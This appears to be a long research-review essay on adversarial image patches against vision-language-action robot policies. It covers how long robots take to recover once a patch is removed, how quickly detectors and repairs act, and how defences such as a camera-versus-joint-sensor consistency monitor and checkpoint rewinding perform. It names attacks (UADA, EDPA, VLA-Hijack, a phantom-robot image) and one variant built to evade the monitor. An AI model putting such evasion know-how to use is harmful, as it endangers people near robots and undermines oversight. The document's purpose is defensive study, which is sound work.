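In this experiment, a state counts as unrecoverable if a particular policy does not finish the task from it within a set budget. Another policy or a larger budget might still succeed.

Step limits are tight in some suites. The usual limit of 520 steps for LIBERO-Long leaves as few as 15 steps beyond the longest human demonstration, according to *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026). In the paper's tests of three VLA policies without an attacker, doubling the limit to 1,040 steps raised success rates by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. Most robots that had run out of steps were stuck, and more time did not help them.

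Some attacked robots may have lost only two seconds and needed a little longer to finish, especially in a suite that leaves so little spare time. The clean runs had enough steps, but they had no detour to make up for. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the recovery test with a larger step budget, although the saved states would make this easy.

Landeg and Tambe also tested a controller that retraced the arm's recent path when a small added network predicted failure, then let the unchanged policy try again. In LIBERO-Long, this reduced failures by 19% for SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, by 30% for π₀.₅ and by 48% for a version of π₀ that outputs its actions as tokens. The controller doesn't put displaced objects back, and its movement can disturb them further. In many ordinary failures, then, the scene was still good enough for a second attempt to succeed.

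A second attempt can also succeed for other reasons, such as the policy happening to choose different actions, and Landeg and Tambe did not separate these effects. Applying the idea to the states that Wu and colleagues saved would give a clean test. A simulator can return the arm to its position in the clean run and leave the objects where the attack left them, or do the reverse. The difference in recovery would show how much of the damage comes from the arm's position and how much from the objects' positions.

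Whether a state is recoverable also depends on the policy. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected states in which a robot had gone off course, mostly without an attacker, and let six policies continue from each one. In the RoboTwin simulator, the policy that had produced a state completed the task in only 15% to 20% of the trials, while the best of the other policies succeeded in 58% to 70%. Part of this gap is due to selection, because the states come from runs that the original policy had failed. Still, the other policies' successes show that many of those states were recoverable.

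A robot is more likely to recover if it is less far off course. On LIBERO, π₀.₅ succeeded in 94.2% of trials from the ordinary starting positions and in 64.4% from the states that Li and colleagues collected. When it took control 30 steps earlier in the same runs, it succeeded in 74.0%. The recovery rates that Wu and colleagues report similarly fall as the attack goes on. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues gave each trial a fresh budget and kept only states of intermediate difficulty, from which four policies together succeeded in 10% to 90% of trials.

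*LIBERO-RECOVER* gives figures for OpenVLA-OFT itself. The policy succeeded in 94.5% to 98.4% of ordinary episodes, depending on the suite, but in only 15.6% to 32.6% of trials that began from a naturally occurring failure. The rate depended strongly on what had gone wrong. In LIBERO-Goal, it was:

- 56.9% when the robot only had to repeat a failed action,
- 30.8% when an object had moved a little and the action had to change,
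- 8.9% when the robot first had to restore an object, such as a displaced bowl,
- 3.9% when something else in the scene blocked the way.

These breakdowns may contain a copying error, since all four rates for OpenVLA-OFT in one group of tasks are identical to those for π₀. The overall pattern still holds for most of the six policies tested, and it is a reason to check whether objects were displaced in the attacked states. If attacks often shift objects, the low recovery rates would be unsurprising even without any effect specific to adversarial images.

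The results also depend on which episodes Wu and colleagues kept. An episode counts at a given removal time only if every compared run has a valid state then. For removal after two seconds, this left 69 of 100 episodes in LIBERO-Long and 89 in LIBERO-Goal. The clean runs recovered in all of these, although the policy fails 9% and 6% of episodes on clean images. The comparison therefore excludes episodes that the policy would have failed anyway.

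That is sensible for measuring the effect of the patch, but it means that the 36.2% recovery rate does not apply to all episodes. If the full-exposure tests used the same 100 episodes, the policy completed 91 of them in LIBERO-Long without a patch, and 22 of those 91 are missing from the last row. If the robot had recovered in all 22, the rate would be 47 of 91, or 52%. The same calculation for LIBERO-Goal gives 40 of 94, or 43%. Even under these generous assumptions, the robot fails to recover in about half of the episodes.

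### A joint that locks and then works again

A robot can also go off course because its body fails. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, then freed it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot completed the task.

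In this test, the camera images are accurate throughout and the policy gives the commands it normally would for those images, but the arm carries out those commands wrongly. The result shows that a policy can end up in a state it can't get out of even when nothing has interfered with its input.

Jo and colleagues attribute the decline to the robot moving further from familiar states, much as the theory of compounding error does. Their test shows that the duration matters, but not whether a locked joint is especially harmful, because they did not compare it with another disturbance of the same size. If the steps with the locked joint count against the step budget, part of the decline comes from lost time.

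Locking one joint for the whole episode reduced the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT from 95.8% to an average of 42.3% over the seven joints. The rate was 0% when the locked joint was one near the base, which the arm needs for most vertical movement, and 79.0% when it was another nearer the hand. Locking the joint near the base makes many tasks physically impossible, so this range overstates the difference for tasks that the robot could still do. Even so, equally long faults can have very different consequences, depending on which movements they prevent.

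Jo and colleagues also found that the robot reached clearly different states with a locked joint than with random noise added to its actions. This difference matters for the controls of Wu and colleagues, which add errors that are a form of action noise. A locked joint produces errors that depend on the arm's position and on what the policy is trying to do, as a patch might. A fault that produced errors as large as the patch's would therefore be a stricter control than a push in a random direction. If robots recovered as rarely from such a fault as from the patch, the lasting harm would come from systematic errors in general, and the adversarial image would be only one way to cause them.

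### No test yet on a physical robot

All the recovery rates above come from simulation. Several groups have attacked physical robots, but they measured success while the attack continued. In Jin and colleagues' 620 trials with their surgical robot, the success rate fell by 61% on average. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), a printed patch lowered the success rate of a tabletop arm from 72.0% to 23.0%, with 100 trials per condition. Jo and colleagues locked a joint on a real arm that had to pick up a bowl and put it down. They kept the joint locked until the end, and the unmodified policy failed every trial.

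Nobody appears to have removed a patch partway through a physical robot's task and counted how often the robot recovers. Experimenters can't restore a physical robot to a saved state, so they can't continue several runs from exactly the same moment, but the basic comparison needs only separate trials. They could use the adversarial patch in half the trials and a random print in the other half, covering it after two seconds in each trial. If the success rates were close to those for OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Long, 20 trials of each kind would give about 7 successes with the adversarial patch and 19 with the random print, a difference too large to explain by chance.

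The comparison with errors of matched size would be harder, because it requires the policy's action on both the patched and the clean image of the same scene. With a printed patch, the camera never records the clean image. If software pastes the patch into the real camera's image, as in the *PASA-KV* experiments, the computer has both versions at every query and can measure the action deviation directly.

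Recovery on a real arm could be better or worse than in simulation. An object that slides into a corner or gets wedged under the gripper can be hard to retrieve, and a hard collision may trigger a protective stop that ends the attempt. But a person can give a real robot more time, whereas a simulated one fails when its step budget runs out.

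## How soon an intervention has to come

In the recovery test, two more seconds under the patch turned most episodes into failures, even though the images were clean afterwards. A defence that waits for signs of an attack therefore has to act quickly. The state of the arm and the scene can keep getting worse until a monitor raises an alarm and the response takes effect, so the relevant delay runs from the first affected action to the first corrected one.

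### From the first affected action to the response

OpenVLA-OFT uses a new image only once per chunk, every 0.4 seconds, so a monitor that checks the policy at each query cannot detect a patch between queries. If the monitor checks the image before the arm starts the new chunk, it can in principle stop the first bad action. If it requires a second suspicious query before intervening, the arm executes a whole bad chunk first.

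Researchers who build failure detectors usually measure from a later event. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines the detection time as the first step at which a failure score reaches a threshold, and the failure time as the step at which the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that it needs an intervention. For *SAFE* (2025), human annotators marked the failure time as when they would have taken control. In unclear cases, they chose a moment after the policy had been stuck for a few seconds or had retried a grasp a few times. The detector could raise an alarm before the marked failure time.

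That is useful for ordinary failures, but an attacked robot may already be beyond recovery by the time a person would step in. An alarm one second before the point the annotator marked could still come several seconds after the patch began to change the actions. For attacks, the delay should be measured from the onset of the attack. *TMT* (2026) does this for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later switches on with a trigger. It lists minimal delay after the trigger appears as one of four requirements for a detector.

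Early alarms also tend to be less reliable. Seligmann and colleagues combine two checks, one based on the policy's internal features and one based on disagreement between chunks. The first detects failures early but is less accurate on its own than the second. Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms but uses up some of the time in which the robot can still recover.

### Switching on a defence after 0.4 or 2 seconds

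Wu and colleagues measured how delay affects recovery without building a detector. They trained a recovery adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen OpenVLA-OFT policy, and switched it on at a fixed time after the attack began. The EDPA patch stayed in view, so the adapter had to produce good actions from patched images.

The training states came from attacked runs, one, two and five chunks after the attack began. From each state, the original policy continued once with the patch and once without it. Wu and colleagues kept a state only if the policy failed with the patch and succeeded without it, so that an intervention was both necessary and possible. This left 151 of 303 states in LIBERO-Long and 198 of 348 in LIBERO-Goal.

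Wu and colleagues labeled each training image with the action that the original policy gives on a clean image of the same state. They trained the adapter until its action on the patched image came close to that label. They also mixed in ordinary demonstrations so that the policy would still work without a patch. They trained with three patches and tested with three others computed from different recordings.

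They compared the adapter with three alternatives that used the same number of training images and steps. One used ordinary image distortions, such as changes in brightness or colour. Another was offline adversarial fine-tuning, which used images from human demonstrations with the patches pasted on, and no attacked runs. The third was the adapter trained only on states from one chunk after the onset. The table shows the success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

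| Method | Long, after 0.4 s | Long, after 2 s | Goal, after 0.4 s | Goal, after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.7 | 7.7 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Image distortions | 7.7 | 7.7 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Offline adversarial fine-tuning | 48.7 | 21.8 | 85.7 | 45.2 |
| Adapter, one-chunk states only | 41.0 | 21.8 | 84.5 | 40.5 |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4 | 20.5 | 88.1 | 39.3 |

The delay before intervention affected success much more than the choice among the three methods trained on patched images. Starting the adapter 1.6 seconds later lowered the success rate by 26.9 percentage points in LIBERO-Long and 48.8 points in LIBERO-Goal, while the three methods differed by at most 7.7 points at any one delay. Wu and colleagues therefore do not claim that their adapter is better than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning.

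Each training run was tested on only 26 episodes in LIBERO-Long and 28 in LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-Long, the adapter's two rates correspond to about 12 and 5 successes out of 26. Repeating the test with three training runs shows how much results vary between runs, but it adds no new episodes. The effect of delay is large enough to take seriously, especially since it appears in both suites and for all three methods, but the differences between the methods are too small to rank them reliably.

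The adapter probably could not make up for a late start because of how it was trained. Its labels are the original policy's actions on clean images, so even a perfect adapter would only match what the original policy does after the patch disappears. It never learned to recover from states where the original policy fails, because the selection rule removed them from training. With the patch still in view, the late adapter reached 20.5% in LIBERO-Long and 39.3% in LIBERO-Goal, compared with 36.2% and 39.3% in the earlier test, where the patch disappeared after two seconds. The two tests did not use the same episodes, so the match in LIBERO-Goal may be partly luck, but it suggests that the robot's state had become the main obstacle.

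Wu and colleagues say that they tested the adapter on states from which the original policy can recover. If they had checked this separately at two seconds, far fewer than 26 episodes should have qualified. They probably selected the episodes at an earlier point, in which case some were already unrecoverable when the late adapter started. Cleaning the images at the same two moments in the same episodes would show how many were unrecoverable.

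A robot could use a policy fine-tuned offline from the first step, with no need for an alarm, because the adapted policies succeeded in 90.0% to 98.9% of clean episodes, about as often as the original. Wu and colleagues report results only for the two delayed starts. In LIBERO-Goal the onset usually comes so early that starting the adapter one chunk later is close to running it all the time, which may partly explain the much higher success rates there. A permanent defence would still have to work on patches that differ from the training patches, and the retrained encoder of Xu and colleagues lost much of its benefit when Jiang strengthened the patch.

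Only an experimenter can know the onset in these experiments, because a real robot has no clean image of the patched scene. Even with that image, the robot would have to wait one chunk to confirm the onset, because the rule needs two large deviations in a row. Starting an intervention after 0.4 seconds is therefore about the best this rule could achieve in real time.

### Comparing the camera with the joint sensors

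A faster alarm needs a signal that can reveal a patch in a single image. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joints, because a patch can distort the camera image without changing the joint sensor readings.

For every image, the defence makes two estimates of where the robot is:

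- From the joint angles, the known shape of the arm and the calibrated position of the camera, it calculates which tiles of the image should show the wrist and gripper.
- From the visual encoder's embeddings, it calculates which tiles look like a robot to the policy. It compares each embedding with the typical robot and background embeddings in clean training images.

The inconsistency score is a weighted distance between the two estimates. It is zero if all the robot-like tiles lie where the joint sensors place the robot, and it grows with their distance from that area. Wang, Li and Xu found that many patches create robot-like embeddings at the patch's location, as if a second arm had entered the scene. Another attack, VLA-Hijack, weakens the embeddings at the real arm. Both effects increase the score.

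If the score exceeds a threshold, the defence calculates which pixels contribute most to it, ignoring the area where the arm should be. It then excludes the most suspicious tiles from the encoder's computation, one at a time, until the score falls below the threshold or it reaches a limit on the number of tiles. The policy computes its action from the remaining tiles.

The next table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites with 100 episodes each. The phantom robot is an image of an extra arm pasted into the scene.

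| Policy | Attack | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| OpenVLA | UADA | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| OpenVLA | EDPA | 0.3 | 62.0 |
| OpenVLA | VLA-Hijack | 2.0 | 62.3 |
| OpenVLA | Phantom robot | 4.0 | 60.3 |
| π₀ | None | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| π₀ | EDPA | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| π₀ | VLA-Hijack | 21.3 | 89.3 |
| π₀ | Phantom robot | 45.3 | 83.0 |

On a real arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl, OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and 5 of 20 with a UPA patch. The defence raised this to 16 of 20, and the monitor detected the attack in every trial.

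Wang, Li and Xu do not report a detection delay in steps or seconds. Their detection rates are for single images, seven from each of 40 episodes per suite. With thresholds set on unattacked images, the monitor flagged on average 97.8% of the attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π₀. A monitor that catches nearly every attacked image will usually raise an alarm at the first one. But misses may well cluster, because successive images look alike, and a run of misses at the start of an attack would cause a long delay.

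The closed-loop results also don't show how a delay would affect success. If the patch was in view from the start, as in most patch experiments, the defence could act before the arm went off course. In that case, the high success rates show that the policy can work from the remaining tiles, but not that it can recover after two seconds of wrong actions.

The response is mild enough that the defence can act immediately on a single alarm. In LIBERO-Long, the monitor flagged 2.3% of the clean images for OpenVLA, or about 12 false alarms in an episode of 520 steps with one query per step. Each false alarm removes a few tiles for one query, and the success rate on clean images was 55% with the defence and 53% without it. If every alarm stopped the arm or sent it back, 12 false alarms could easily ruin the episode, so the monitor would have to wait for confirmation.

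The alarm also does not go off if an attack leaves the robot's appearance intact and instead misleads the policy about the objects. Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge this limitation. They tested a version of UADA designed to also keep the inconsistency score low, but it evaded detection only when it lost most of its effect on the task.

### How long a repair takes

After the alarm, the robot still needs a usable image, and computing one can take longer than a chunk. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay for OpenVLA. Its method looks for image regions that hold the policy's attention for reasons the arm's position does not explain. It tries nine edits on them, such as grey filling and blurring, and keeps an edit only if it draws the policy's attention away from the region and passes further checks.

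The full search runs every 20 steps and takes 5.9 seconds on a fast graphics card. In between, the method reuses the chosen edit, and each step takes 0.26 seconds, about the same as without a defence. The average is 0.55 seconds per step, compared with 2.4 and 6.3 seconds for two older methods of removing patches.

A real arm that kept moving at 20 actions a second during the full search would execute 117 actions. It could stop and wait instead, so a slow repair would take longer but the error would not grow. Wu and colleagues measured delay in executed actions, not seconds.

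The 20-step interval between full searches can add up to another second of delay at 20 steps a second, because the method would not look for a patch that came into view just after one search until the next. Zhu and colleagues kept each patch at a fixed place in the image, so their tests don't cover this case. Under UADA, their method raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9%, compared with 68.8% without an attack. Searching at every step would shorten the delay, but when they did this and also removed the method's memory of earlier edits, success fell to 4.2%. They attribute the drop to the loss of continuity between edits.

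Unnecessary repairs also do harm. When a harmless patch of shuffled pixels was in view, the defence lowered the success rate on LIBERO-Long from 43.3% to 18.3%.

In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a disturbance that begins partway through a run. After a short clean period, a checked pattern appeared in both of π₀'s camera views and stayed there. The pattern was not optimised to mislead the policy, but it lowered the success rate from 93.0% to 49.3%. Their system estimates the pattern from the last clean image and the first disturbed one, subtracts it, and checks the resulting actions before the arm executes them. This brought the success rate back up to 90.3%. The method needs a clean image from the same run, which is unavailable if a patch is present from the start. It also needs the pattern to be semi-transparent, because it cannot reconstruct the scene behind an opaque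 patch.

Executing fewer actions per query lets the policy react sooner, but this helps only if the camera images are trustworthy. When the disturbance was a slow drift added to the actions, success rose from 83.1% to 89.9% because the policy corrected the drift more often. When the pattern corrupted the images, success fell from 49.3% to 32.4% because the arm received more actions computed from corrupted images.

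Sometimes no repair is possible, for example when an attacker replays one old image forever. The system of Yu and colleagues then stops the arm. In all 2,000 test episodes, it did so within its set limits, after an average of 2.0 further actions. Without the stop, the arm executed 259.2 more actions after the alarm, or 13 seconds of motion at 20 actions a second. These counts exclude the time between the first replayed image and the alarm. A stopped robot also counts as a failed episode, so success rates don't measure the benefit of stopping quickly.

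### Returning the arm to an earlier state

All the repairs described so far leave the arm where it is, even if the policy cannot finish the task from there. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), a survey of attacks on computer-controlled machines, notes that a system must always recover after detecting an attack, but that relatively few publications deal with recovery.

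Zheng and colleagues built such a return into Rewind-IL, the system that raises an alarm when successive action chunks disagree. Before the robot starts work, a vision-language model reviews the demonstration videos and marks checkpoints, moments that would be safe to restart from, such as just after a grasp. The system stores the policy's internal features for a typical example of each checkpoint. During a run, it compares the current features with the stored ones and records the arm's position at the closest match. After an alarm, the arm moves directly to the position recorded for the latest checkpoint.

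They tested this on a real two-armed robot in six tasks, with 20 attempts per task in each condition. In one condition, a person interfered during every attempt, nudging objects or reopening a drawer until part of the task visibly failed. The ordinary policy then succeeded in 18.3% of attempts, and the version with the return in 76.7%. Without interference, the rates were 66.7% and 80.0%.

Where the arm returned to mattered most. In one comparison, the arm moved back only until the alarm signal cleared, and success under interference was 20.8%, hardly better than with no return. Zheng and colleagues explain that the arm then stops on the same path that led to the failure. With a different detector but the same checkpoints, success was still 67.5%.

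They call the interference adversarial, but it was a person moving objects, and the camera images were accurate throughout. The person also stopped before the robot tried again. Rewind-IL has not been tested against an adversarial patch, and there are several reasons why the result might not carry over:

- The alarm may not sound. In Jiang's test, the same disagreement measure missed a fixed patch in every episode.
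- The system uses the policy's visual features to recognise checkpoints, and a patch can distort those features.
- If the patch is still in view after the return, the policy starts going wrong again.
- There may be no checkpoint yet. The robot must have passed a checkpoint by more than 30 steps, or one second on this robot, before the system can return to it. In LIBERO-Goal, the patch usually takes effect within the first half second.

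Returning the arm to a checkpoint could still make a late alarm less harmful. After the return, what matters is how much time is left and what the arm did to the objects, not how far off course it had gone. Zheng and colleagues return only the arm, not the objects, and leave checking the scene before a return to future work.

A defence against a patch would need both to clean the image and to return the robot to a good position. Each system described here does only one of these. Combining the masking of Wang, Li and Xu with a return to a checkpoint, and starting both at several fixed delays after the attack begins, would show how much later the defence can start when it includes the return.
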